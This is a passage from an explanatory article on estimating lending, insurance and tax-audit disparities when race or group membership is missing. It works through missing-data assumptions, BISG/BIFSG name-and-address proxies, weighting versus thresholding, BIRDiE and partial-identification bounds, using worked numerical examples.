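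These tests show that selecting people stage by stage can work nearly as well as central planning. They are weaker evidence that DF² works with incomplete records, because Goel and colleagues do not describe deleting any records before estimating the chances of success. They also reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features, and the German data already excluded everyone whose loan the bank refused. In hiring, the people who made past decisions often relied on impressions they did not record. If those impressions also predict success directly, the one quantity DF² needs, P(Y | X₁, X₂), is not recoverable.

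### When nobody knows the right graph

These results all depend on having the right graph, and several graphs can fit the same data. Lin and Liu show this with a survey of 803 Jewish Israelis, using conscientiousness, authoritarian tendencies and support for a two-state solution. They deleted some of the answers about the two-state solution with a probability that depended only on the two personality measures, so the data were MAR.

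If conscientiousness affects authoritarian tendencies, its total effect on support is −0.560 in their model, and neither regression they ran on the complete rows gave that figure. If authoritarian tendencies affect conscientiousness, the total effect is −0.305, and a regression on the complete rows that includes both measures gives a similar figure. The two theories differ only in which trait affects the other, and the survey cannot show which theory is right.

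Mohan and Pearl prove that no algorithm can decide from data alone whether a quantity is recoverable. Their proof uses two graphs that fit exactly the same data and a quantity that is recoverable under only one of them. Checking the completed data does not help either. If an analyst assumes that income has no effect on whether people report it, and fills in the missing incomes accordingly, the completed data will always be consistent with the assumption.

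To learn the graph itself from incomplete data, *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery* (2026) relies on assumptions that include no self-masking, which means that no variable affects whether its own value is missing. This assumption fails when a lender's applicants withhold their race because of their race.

But the data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong. If disclosure depends only on group membership, people with blanks have the same approval rate as others in their group, so their overall approval rate must lie between the two groups' recorded rates, apart from sampling noise. In case (ii), the second lender's recorded approval rates are 60% for group a and 57.1% for group b, but it approved only 200 of the 640 people with blanks, or 31%. The lender can therefore rule out that disclosure depends on group alone, and should not trust the 2.9-point gap.

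In case (i), where disclosure depends only on group, the recorded approval rates are 60% for group a and 40% for group b, and the lender approved 360 of the 800 people with blanks, or 45%. If the lender assumes that disclosure depends only on group, it can work out that 200 of the blanks came from group a and 600 from group b. Mohan and Pearl use the same idea to recover incomes that people withhold because of how high or low they are, using a fully recorded variable that affects income.

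The data can pass this check even if the assumption is false. The 800 blanks could instead have come from 400 people in group a, 300 of them approved, and 400 people in group b, 60 of them approved. The true approval rates would then be 65% and 27.5%, a gap of 37.5 points instead of 20, but the lender's file would look the same.

A similar check for predictive parity uses only approved borrowers, whose repayments the lender can see. If approved borrowers in each group disclose their group at the same rate whether or not they repay, the repayment rate among those who left it blank must lie between the two groups' recorded repayment rates. The lender cannot run this check for equalized odds, because it would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid.

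Collecting new data can settle questions that can't be answered from the existing file. Mohan and Pearl mention double sampling, in which researchers track down a random sample of the people who did not respond. Among applicants who left the race box blank, the lender could contact a random 100 who were approved and a random 100 who were denied, then compare their answers with those already on file. It would need answers from nearly all of them, since people who decline a second time may differ from those who agree.

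## Inferring the missing attribute from names, addresses and other data

A lender that does not know its applicants' race can guess it from their names and addresses. Some lenders have no other option, because US law generally bars companies from asking about race when they make car loans or issue credit cards. The law also forbids these companies to discriminate by race, so regulators who check them have to infer applicants' race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) report in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that such inferences supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender. Critics objected that the method exaggerated racial disparities, which it can do, but it can also hide them.

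### How BISG works

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two kinds of US Census data. One is a list of surnames and the racial make-up of the people who hold them. According to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the 2010 list has about 160,000 surnames, each of which occurs at least 100 times. The other is the racial make-up of small areas, such as census tracts. For a person with surname S who lives in area G, BISG estimates the probability of belonging to group a as

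P(A = a | S, G) = P(A = a | S) × P(G | A = a) / Σ P(A = b | S) × P(G | A = b)

where the sum runs over all groups b. P(A = a | S) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group a, and P(G | A = a) is the share of group a's whole population that lives in the area.

For example, suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, leaving other groups aside. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 white Americans and 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black. Adding her address therefore raises the probability that she is Black from 40% to 1.2/1.8, or 67%.

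An extension called BIFSG also uses the first name, multiplying each group's product by the share of that group with the name. If 1 in 1,000 white people and 2 in 1,000 Black people share the applicant's first name, the products become 0.6 and 2.4, and the probability that she is Black rises to 80%. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) is one source for these shares, with a list of 4,250 first names compiled from mortgage applications.

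About 10% of people have a surname that is not in the Census table. For them, BISG uses the national racial mix in place of a surname probability, so its prediction depends only on their address. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) instead predicts the racial mix of these missing surnames with a model trained on the surnames in the table.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if surname and residence are independent within each group. Among white people, for example, being named Smith should be unrelated to where someone lives. This is not quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points to a larger problem with broad categories. The Census category "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese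 descent, among others, who have different surnames and live in different places.

The racial makeup of a lender's applicants may also differ from that of their neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood is half Black but only a quarter of its mortgage applicants are, Census figures will overstate the share of applicants who are Black. McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national racial shares with those of the population under study, if the analyst knows them. Despite these problems, they report that BISG is generally well calibrated, meaning that about 67% of the people to whom it gives a 67% probability of being Black are Black. But good calibration does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a disparity.

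### Labelling people or weighting them

An analyst has two common ways to use the applicant's 67%. Thresholding gives her a single label if her probability for some group exceeds a cutoff, such as 50% or 80%. Weighting counts her as two thirds of a Black applicant and one third of a white one. If Z stands for whatever the proxy uses, such as name and address, the weighted approval rate for group a is

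Σ P(A = a | Z) × Ŷ / Σ P(A = a | Z)

where both sums run over all applicants. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* adds up probabilities in this way to estimate the racial mix of claimants, because BISG is not meant for assigning a race to individual records.

With a cutoff of 80%, the applicant gets no label and drops out of the analysis, as does everyone else with no probability above 80%. This is listwise deletion again, with the same risk of distorting approval rates. Black applicants who are labelled as Black tend to live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which may be poorer than other Black applicants' neighbourhoods.

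Thresholding can fail badly even when everyone gets a label. Chen and colleagues show this with a town that has a rich neighbourhood and a poor one, each with 100 loan applicants. Group a makes up 70 of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and group b makes up the rest. The proxy uses only the address, so with a cutoff of 50% everyone in the rich neighbourhood gets the label a and everyone in the poor one gets the label b. The table has their two lending policies, and a third in which the lender favours group a everywhere:

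| Lending policy | Approved in rich area, a and b | Approved in poor area, a and b | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income matters | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Lender favours b | 70% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Lender favours a | 60% and 50% | 60% and 50% | 10 points | 4 points | 1.6 points |

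When only income matters, the lender approves 70 of the 100 people in group a and 30 of the 100 in group b, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding labels the 30 approved members of b as a and the 30 refused members of a as b, so everyone labelled a has a loan and nobody labelled b does. Weighting counts each of the 100 approved people as 0.7 of a member of a and 0.3 of a member of b, which gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%.

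When the lender favours b, it approves 49 + 6 = 55 people from group a and 24 + 21 = 45 from group b. It approves 73 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one, so thresholding gives a gap of 46 points. Weighting gives 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% for group a and 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8% for group b.

### Where the weighted estimate goes wrong

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, the weighted approval rate for group a differs from the true one by

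−E[Cov(1(A = a), Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = a)

Here 1(A = a) is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else, and E is the average over all applicants. The covariance is positive if members of a get loans more often than other people with the same Z, and negative if they get them less often. Weighting is therefore correct if people with the same name and address have the same chance of a loan whatever their race, as they do in the invented town when only income matters.

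With two groups, the covariance in a neighbourhood is the share of a, times the share of b, times the gap between their rates (a minus b) in that neighbourhood. When the lender favours b, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by 0.5 and changing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points for group a. The error for group b is −4.2 points, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too high.

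The lender that favours group a is more worrying. It treats neighbours differently because of their group, which is what a regulator wants to detect, but weighting shows only 1.6 points of the 10-point gap. McCartan and colleagues prove that, with two groups, weighting understates one group's advantage if that group does better than the other at every combination of surname, location and other recorded features. An auditor with good reason to believe this condition holds can treat the weighted gap as a minimum.

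A lender that knows some applicants' race can make the covariance in the formula zero by including the decision in Z, because everyone with the same Z then has the same decision. The lender with 2,000 applicants can divide the refused applicants whose race is missing between the groups in the same proportions as the refused applicants whose race it knows, and do the same for approved applicants. This gives the true rates of 60% and 45%, because race is missing at random (MAR) in this lender's data.

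Inferring race from names and addresses without using the approval decision can give a less accurate estimate of the approval gap than deleting applicants whose race is missing. Suppose the only thing we can infer about the 580 applicants with missing race is their overall mix, which is 260 white and 320 Black. If we count each of them as 260/580 white and 320/580 Black and add them to the applicants whose race is recorded, the approval rates are 58.7% for white applicants and 46.3% for Black applicants. The estimated gap is then 12.4 points, compared with 13.4 under deletion and a true gap of 15. More informative names would bring the estimate closer to 15.

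### Thresholds and weights in mortgage data

To measure these errors in practice, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The records include self-reported race but no names, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone and compared the resulting gaps with the true ones.

Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Thresholding overstated the gaps in loan approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the error tended to grow with the cutoff. Most of the error came from underestimating approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants. A high cutoff kept only those who lived in tracts where their own group was large enough to pass it, and they got loans less often than those who lived elsewhere.

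Weighting understated the same gaps. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the formula predicts an underestimate in that case. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction and weighting was nearly right. Chen and colleagues suggest that this group lives in more mixed areas and is closer to white applicants in economic status.

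A low cutoff gave smaller errors, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on it. Differences between tracts pushed the estimate up while differences within tracts pushed it down, and at a cutoff of 50% the two happened to offset each other more. An auditor without the true labels cannot tell which cutoff would do this in another dataset. The errors may also differ in size for BISG, which adds surnames.

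### Regressions on inferred race

Many audits go beyond comparing averages and use a regression to adjust for factors such as age. Draft rules for insurers in Colorado contemplate tests of this kind with inferred race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show what the resulting coefficients measure. If βₖ is the true effect for group k, the expected coefficient for people with the label j, before any adjustment, is

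Σ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × βₖ

where the sum runs over all true groups k. The coefficient for the label "Black" is therefore a mixture of the effects for Black people and for everyone else who has that label. This assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group.

The test used 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. It matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and ZIP code, and gave each voter the most likely label under BIFSG. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black, and of those labelled white, 86% were white. These figures make BIFSG look more accurate than it is, because it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% of them as white.

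By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. People labelled Black include many white voters, which brings their expected average down to $2.08 above the true white average. People labelled white include some Black voters and members of other groups, which raises their average by $0.37. Mixing should therefore shrink the gap to $1.71. But when Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the labels, the gap was $3.42. These are the gaps for each group compared with white voters, in dollars a month:

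| | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The difference arises because mislabelled people are not typical of their group. BIFSG tends to give people the label of the group common where they live. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what the sample average would predict, the number of Black labels minus the number of actual Black voters rose by about 22. White voters whom BIFSG labels Black therefore tend to live in ZIP codes with many Black residents, where premiums are higher, while Black voters whom it labels white tend to live where premiums are lower. This sorts people partly by the price of insurance in their area, which widens the measured gap if the sorting is strong. If it is weak, the gap narrows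 because the labels mix members of the two groups.

After adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap still differed between self-reported race ($1.74) and inferred race ($2.27). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two figures were within six cents of each other. The data may also exaggerate the effect of sorting, because everyone in the study has the same car, credit and driving record, so premiums can differ only by ZIP code, age and gender.

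Xin and colleagues cite earlier studies of mortgage data in which BISG overstated racial disparities. They also cite a study by Greenwald and colleagues in which inferred race understated racial disparities in loan approvals, compared with race judged from images.

### Discarding the probabilities

A regression can also use the probabilities instead of labels. In the invented town, the lender that favours group a approves 57% of applicants in the neighbourhood where 70% belong to a, and 53% where 30% do. Approval rises by 4 points when the share of a rises by 40, so it would rise by 10 points if the share went from 0 to 100%, which matches the true gap. For the lender that considers only income, approval differs by 100 points between the neighbourhoods, so the same calculation gives 100/0.4, an impossible gap of 250 points. Weighting gave the right gap for this lender but was badly wrong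 for the one that favours a.

The two methods need different assumptions. Weighting requires race to make no difference to the outcome once the analyst knows the name and address. The regression requires the probability to make no difference to the outcome once the analyst knows the person's race and the other factors in the regression. This second assumption fails for the income-based lender because living in the rich neighbourhood helps applicants of either group.

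*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) analyzes what happens when an analyst replaces the probabilities in the regression with the most likely label. If the regression's assumptions hold and the probabilities are calibrated, the regression on probabilities estimates the true gaps τ, but the regression on labels estimates 𝒜τ. With two groups, 𝒜 is a single number. In the invented town it is 0.4, so thresholding shrinks the 10-point gap to 4. With more groups, 𝒜 is a matrix, and it can shrink some gaps far more than others. An analyst can calculate 𝒜 from the probabilities and the other factors without knowing anyone's race.

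Using labels instead of probabilities also makes the result look more certain than it is. In simulations with four groups and 8,000 people, the regression on probabilities produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. With labels, the intervals were 39% narrower and contained the true value only 1% of the time. With probabilities rounded to multiples of 0.2, the intervals contained it 91% of the time.

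Kurbucz then tried both regressions on the turnout of 464,700 registered voters in one North Carolina county, using the surname probabilities from the Census. These are the gaps in turnout compared with white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations:

| | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
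| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The probabilities gave much better estimates of the two large gaps, but the labels came closer on the small gap between Black and white voters. Both regressions did badly in another test, on the Adult census data. Kurbucz predicted race partly from people's occupations and then measured racial gaps in income. Occupation affects income directly, which violates the assumption. One combination of gaps was −0.584 using the probabilities, compared with −0.079 using recorded race.

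Labelling each person with their most likely race can distort even simple counts. If 100 people each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, about 40 of them are Black, but labelling counts none. Kurbucz cites a study by Dong and colleagues, who found that a commercial voter file undercounted Black voters by 28.2 points and attributed 11.9 of those points to this kind of labelling.

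### BIRDiE

McCartan and colleagues designed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE) to correct estimates based on BISG. It allows a person's location to affect the outcome directly, and relies on differences between people who live in the same place but have different surnames.

For example, suppose that in one neighbourhood 80% of applicants with a certain surname are white, compared with 30% of those with another surname, and all the others are Black. The lender approves 58% of applicants with the mostly white surname and 53% of those with the other. If w and b are the approval rates for white and Black applicants, and the lender ignores surnames, then

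0.8w + 0.2b = 58

0.3w + 0.7b = 53

The only solution is w = 60 and b = 50, a gap of 10 points. If the two surnames are equally common, weighting gives 56.6% and 54.1%, a gap of 2.5 points. The overall disparity comes from repeating the calculation in every neighbourhood and averaging each group's results according to where its members live.

Real neighbourhoods have many surnames with a few people each, so the equations never fit exactly. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model to all the data at once. It starts from the BISG probabilities, estimates each group's approval rate, uses those rates to update everyone's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. For example, an approved applicant with the mostly white surname goes from an 80% chance of being white to 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 83%. The updated probabilities take the decision into account,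 which is enough to remove the bias of weighting, according to the formula of Chen and colleagues.

In addition to BISG's assumptions, the method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded features. McCartan and colleagues consider this more plausible than the assumption behind weighting, since race affects many parts of life that a name and address do not capture.

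In a test of BIRDiE on North Carolina party registration, the share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The most popular BISG-based estimator put the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE put it at 48.5, which removes about 80% of the error. Applying BIRDiE to US tax records, which contain no information on race, showed that Black and Hispanic taxpayers were much less likely than white and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction.

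The assumption about surnames fails if the decision-maker discriminates by name. If a loan officer refuses people because their surnames sound Black, Black applicants with such names will do worse than Black applicants with other names. Broad racial categories cause a similar problem. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American with the surname Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian Americans, so the surname may predict a loan decision even among Asian applicants. They propose an adjustment that uses data on how surnames relate to narrower ethnic groups.

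*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers what to do when using location to infer race biases the estimates. One option is to infer race from surname alone, which avoids this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

### Married surnames

Most American women who marry men take their husband's surname, so a woman's surname may reflect her husband's race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect among more than 38 million voters in six states that record self-reported race. BIFSG correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women. Among Hispanic voters, the figures were 85.8% for men and 79.0% for women.

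These errors do not cancel out, because women who marry someone of another race differ politically from other women of their own race. Of Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 51.9% of those with an Asian partner were Democrats, compared with 35.4% of those with a white partner. Many of the women with white partners have surnames that suggest they are white, so estimates for Asian women give them too little weight. BIRDiE estimated that the gap in Democratic registration between Asian women and men was 9.4 points, but the true gap was 5.2 points.

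Dasanaike gives a formula for how far married surnames shift a weighted estimate for the women of a group:

m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ) / (m × aₘ + (1 − m) × aₒ) × δ

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The proxy gives these women an average probability aₘ of belonging to their own race, and gives the group's other women an average of aₒ. The average outcome of the two sets of women differs by δ. For example, if 13% of the women have such surnames, the probabilities average 10% for them and 70% for the others, and the average outcome differs by 15 points, the estimate is off by 1.6 points. The bias is largest where few members of the group live, since more of them marry outside it. In Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, the predicted error in the Democratic share of Asian women is 3.0 to 4.1 points, compared with 0.7 in New York.

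Using a woman's maiden name, where her middle name reveals it, reduced BIRDiE's error in the gender gap from 4.2 points to 2.8. For other women who share a surname with their partner, omitting the surname further reduced the error to 1.2 points. But omitting surnames made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate, because it discarded useful information about their race.

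The address can cause the same problem in other countries. *ℓBISG* (2026) extends BISG to places that have lists of typical names for each group but no table of names by race. Dasanaike examined its predictions of religious sect in Lebanon, where a married woman keeps her surname but moves to the electoral register of her husband's home district. Among women registered under another sect, predictions from name and district were right 29.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% for predictions from the name alone.

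### Why a more accurate proxy can give a worse estimate

It is tempting to choose whichever proxy predicts group membership most accurately. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, tested this on the Adult data. They trained several models to predict people's sex, then used the predictions to measure an income model's equal-opportunity gap between men and women. The true gap was 11.5 points:

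| Model used to predict sex | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

The least accurate model gave the closest estimate. The ranking may be partly luck, since there is only one dataset and the accuracies are similar. Still, the support vector machine almost doubled the gap despite being nearly as accurate as the best model.

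Accuracy is a poor guide because it ignores who the errors affect. Suppose each group has the same number of people who would repay, and that among them the proxy's errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. Let g₀ and g₁ be the shares of these people whom the proxy mislabels in groups 0 and 1. Awasthi and colleagues show that the measured gap in true-positive rates is then the true gap times

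|1 − g₀ − g₁| / (1 − (g₀ − g₁)²)

If the proxy mislabels 20% of each group, this factor is 0.6, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. If it mislabels nobody in group 0 and 40% of group 1, it makes the same number of errors, but the factor is 0.71 and the measured gap is 7.1 points. In the second case, everyone labelled 1 really belongs to group 1, so the measured rate for group 1 is exactly right. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for a given number of errors, this factor is closest to 1 when the errors are as uneven as possible. Making the proxy equally accurate for both groups would therefore make the audit less accurate for the same number of errors.

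An auditor who learns the true groups of a small sample of people can estimate this factor and divide the measured gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on English and German footballers, predicting nationality from names and measuring the gap for a model that predicts high wages. The true gap averaged 14 points, and the uncorrected estimate was off by an average of 8.3 points. When the correction used the true nationalities of 100 players, the error fell to 5.4 points. Estimating the gap from those 100 players alone gave an error of 8.4 points.

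The correction can make the estimate worse if the proxy's errors are related to the decisions. In the Adult data, which clearly violated the assumption, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate. For such cases, Awasthi and colleagues developed a method for collecting the true group of the people about whom the proxy is least certain. It needed far fewer answers than choosing people at random. A lender could use it to decide which applicants with a blank race box to contact first.

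An auditor without true labels has to rely on assumptions. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves this for systems that rank people by a score. Suppose a proxy labels everyone in the top half of a ranking as a man and everyone in the bottom half as a woman. If the labels are correct, every man ranks above every woman. But the proxy might instead be picking up the same information as the score, with both unrelated to sex. The auditor would see the same scores and labels in both cases, so without further assumptions they couldn't tell whether the ranking was perfectly fair or as unfair as possible.

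## Bounding a disparity that the data cannot pin down

An auditor can report every value of the disparity that fits the data instead of choosing between untestable assumptions. Economists call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems from sampling error. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not remove an identification problem, because several different populations would produce the same data.

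The simplest example is a missing outcome. Suppose a lender knows what happened to 900 of its 1,000 borrowers, and 810 of them repaid. If none of the other 100 repaid, the repayment rate is 81%, and if they all did, it is 91%. The range is 10 percentage points wide, the same as the share of borrowers whose outcome is missing. Missing group membership creates more uncertainty, because a borrower whose group is unknown could belong to either group and so affects both groups' rates.

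### The range in case (ii)

In case (ii), the second lender has group records for 800 members of a and 560 members of b. It approved 480 of the first group and 320 of the second. Another 640 applicants left the group question blank, and the lender approved 200 of them and refused 440. The true gap, a's approval rate minus b's, is 20 points.

The gap is largest if all the approved blanks belong to a and all the refused ones belong to b:

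a: (480 + 200) / (800 + 200) = 680/1,000 = 68%

b: 320 / (560 + 440) = 320/1,000 = 32%

That is a gap of 36 points. The opposite split gives the smallest gap:

a: 480 / (800 + 440) = 480/1,240 = 38.7%

b: (320 + 200) / (560 + 200) = 520/760 = 68.4%

Now the gap is −29.7 points. Every other split gives a gap within this range, because moving an approved applicant from b to a raises a's rate and lowers b's, and moving a refused applicant does the reverse. With 32% of the group records blank, the range is almost 66 points wide, and the lender can't tell which group it favours.

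One extra fact helps a lot. Suppose an anonymous survey of all applicants shows that each group has 1,000 members. Then 200 of the blanks must come from a and 440 from b. Let x be the number of approved applicants among a's 200 blanks. The other 200 − x approved blanks belong to b, so the rates are

a: (480 + x) / 1,000

b: (320 + 200 − x) / 1,000

and the gap is (2x − 40)/1,000. Since x can be anything from 0 to 200, the gap lies between −4 and +36 points. The upper end hasn't moved, because the split that produced it already had 1,000 people in each group. The lower end rose by almost 26 points, because it had relied on a having 1,240 members.

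### Two datasets that share only proxies

Many lenders have no group records. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, worked out the range of disparities consistent with the data for an auditor with two datasets. The main dataset has decisions, proxies Z such as surname and address, and perhaps outcomes. The auxiliary dataset, such as a census, has the same proxies and the sensitive attribute, but no decisions. Nothing links a person in one dataset to the same person in the other.

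For each value of Z, the auditor therefore knows what share of people belong to group a and what share got approval, but not how much the two shares overlap. The overlap has limits, though:

max(0, P(A = a | Z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) − 1) ≤ P(A = a, Ŷ = 1 | Z) ≤ min(P(A = a | Z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z))

The invented town has a rich and a poor neighbourhood of 100 applicants each, and its lender favours group a. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to a and the lender approves 57 people. All 57 could belong to a, and at least 27 must, because only 30 applicants belong to b. In the poor neighbourhood, 30 applicants belong to a and the lender approves 53 people, of whom between 0 and 30 belong to a. Across the town, the lender therefore approved between 27 and 87 of a's 100 applicants. It approved 110 people in all, which leaves between 23 and 83 of b's 100. The gap in approval rates, a minus b, lies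 between −56 and +64 percentage points, and the true gap is 10.

Kallus and colleagues prove that this range is sharp, meaning that it contains all the values that fit both datasets and no others. They also prove that the range shrinks to a single number only if, for almost every value of Z, the proxies determine either the person's group or their outcomes. For the lender that looks only at income, the address determines the decision, so the gap is exactly 40 points.

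For two groups, there are similar formulas for true-positive and false-positive rates. With more groups or extra assumptions, a computer has to search for the extreme values. One such assumption, smoothness, limits how much the relationship between race and decisions can change between people with similar incomes.

Their lending example used 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, by white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. The proxies were county, income, or both. Every range contained the true disparity, but all were wide and included zero. Sampling error was small by comparison, so more applications would hardly have narrowed them. Adding income to county barely narrowed the range. A strict smoothness assumption narrowed the income-only range more, and implied that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants'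 or about the same, but it left the size of any gap very unclear.

This test was made easier by using the full set of mortgage applications as the auxiliary data, because they described the right population. Census data may not match the applicants, so the range calculated from them could exclude the true value. The lack of surnames in the applications made the test harder.

The ranges were more informative in the health example, which involved warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues took 4,891 patients with known correct doses, fitted a model that recommended a high or low dose, and hid race in half of the data. They then compared true-positive rates, meaning the share of patients needing a high dose who were recommended one. With genetic markers as the proxy, the range clearly showed that the rate was lower for Asian patients than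 for others. When they added current medications, it also showed that the rate was higher for Black patients than for everyone else combined. Even then, they could not tell whether the rate was higher for white or Black patients. The markers worked well because they predict both race and dose, which a name or address rarely does nearly as well.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

An auditor who wants a narrower range has to make an assumption, but it can be weaker than those needed for a single estimate. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with about 148 million American tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record race, so the paper uses BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black.

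They then calculated the disparity in two familiar ways: weighting people by their probabilities, and regressing the decision on the probabilities. Let A = 1 for Black taxpayers, Ŷ = 1 for an audit, q the estimated probability and D the true disparity. If the probabilities are calibrated and the sample is large,

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | q)] / Var(A)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, q | A)] / Var(q)

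The first covariance is the source of error in weighting, and is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher probability. When both are positive, weighting gives a lower bound and regression gives an upper bound. When both are negative, the bounds swap. The auditor needs to know only the signs of the covariances.

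The town shows how much depends on those signs. All figures are in percentage points:

| Lending policy | True gap | Weighting | Regression on probabilities | Range with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income matters | 40 | 40 | 250 | exactly 40 |
| Lender favours b | 10 | 18.4 | 115 | −14 to 94 |
| Lender favours a | 10 | 1.6 | 10 | −56 to 64 |

For the lender that favours b, the covariances have opposite signs. Members of a do worse than their neighbours, but people in a's main neighbourhood do better than people elsewhere. Both estimates are then too high, and the true gap lies outside the supposed bounds.

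Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive for tax audits. For instance, Black households have lower marriage rates, a difference that names and addresses don't fully capture, and unmarried people who claim children may face more audits. To check, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both were positive. Reweighting this sample to resemble the whole country did not change the signs, and records from six other states gave similar results.

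By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these bounds, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for others. The assumption-free method of Kallus and colleagues could not rule out a disparity in either direction.

The assumption did not hold equally well for all taxpayers. Among people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the sign of one covariance was uncertain. The estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the true gap in the North Carolina records was slightly above the regression estimate. Among people who did claim the credit, the evidence supported the assumed signs of both covariances, and the bounds were 1.95 and 2.89 points. These bounds were precise enough to justify looking for a cause.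 In simulations, choosing returns by total underreported tax instead of by wrongly claimed credits led to lower audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants.

In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) extended the method to true-positive and false-positive rates. They tested it on models predicting voter turnout in six southern states, using 150,000 people per state and the true race of only 1,500. The assumption-free bounds ran from about −50 to +50 points. The new bounds were 3.8 times narrower on average, nearly always showed the direction of the disparity, and contained the true value within their margins of error.

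That comparison makes the method look a little better than it is. The 1,500 people were a random sample, so an auditor could compare Black and non-Black people within it directly. If a quarter of them were Black, the margin of error for a gap in predicted turnout would be about ±6 points, an interval 12 points wide. Bounds 3.8 times narrower than a 100-point range are still about 26 points wide. The covariance method is more useful when the people with known race are not a random sample of the population, as in the tax study.

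### When the auditor has only the model and public tables

An outside auditor may not have access to a bank's decisions about real people. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank whose model uses savings and occupation. The auditor can run the model, knows how savings and occupation are jointly distributed among the bank's customers, and can get a census table of occupation by ethnicity. But the auditor doesn't know how savings and ethnicity are related among people with the same occupation.

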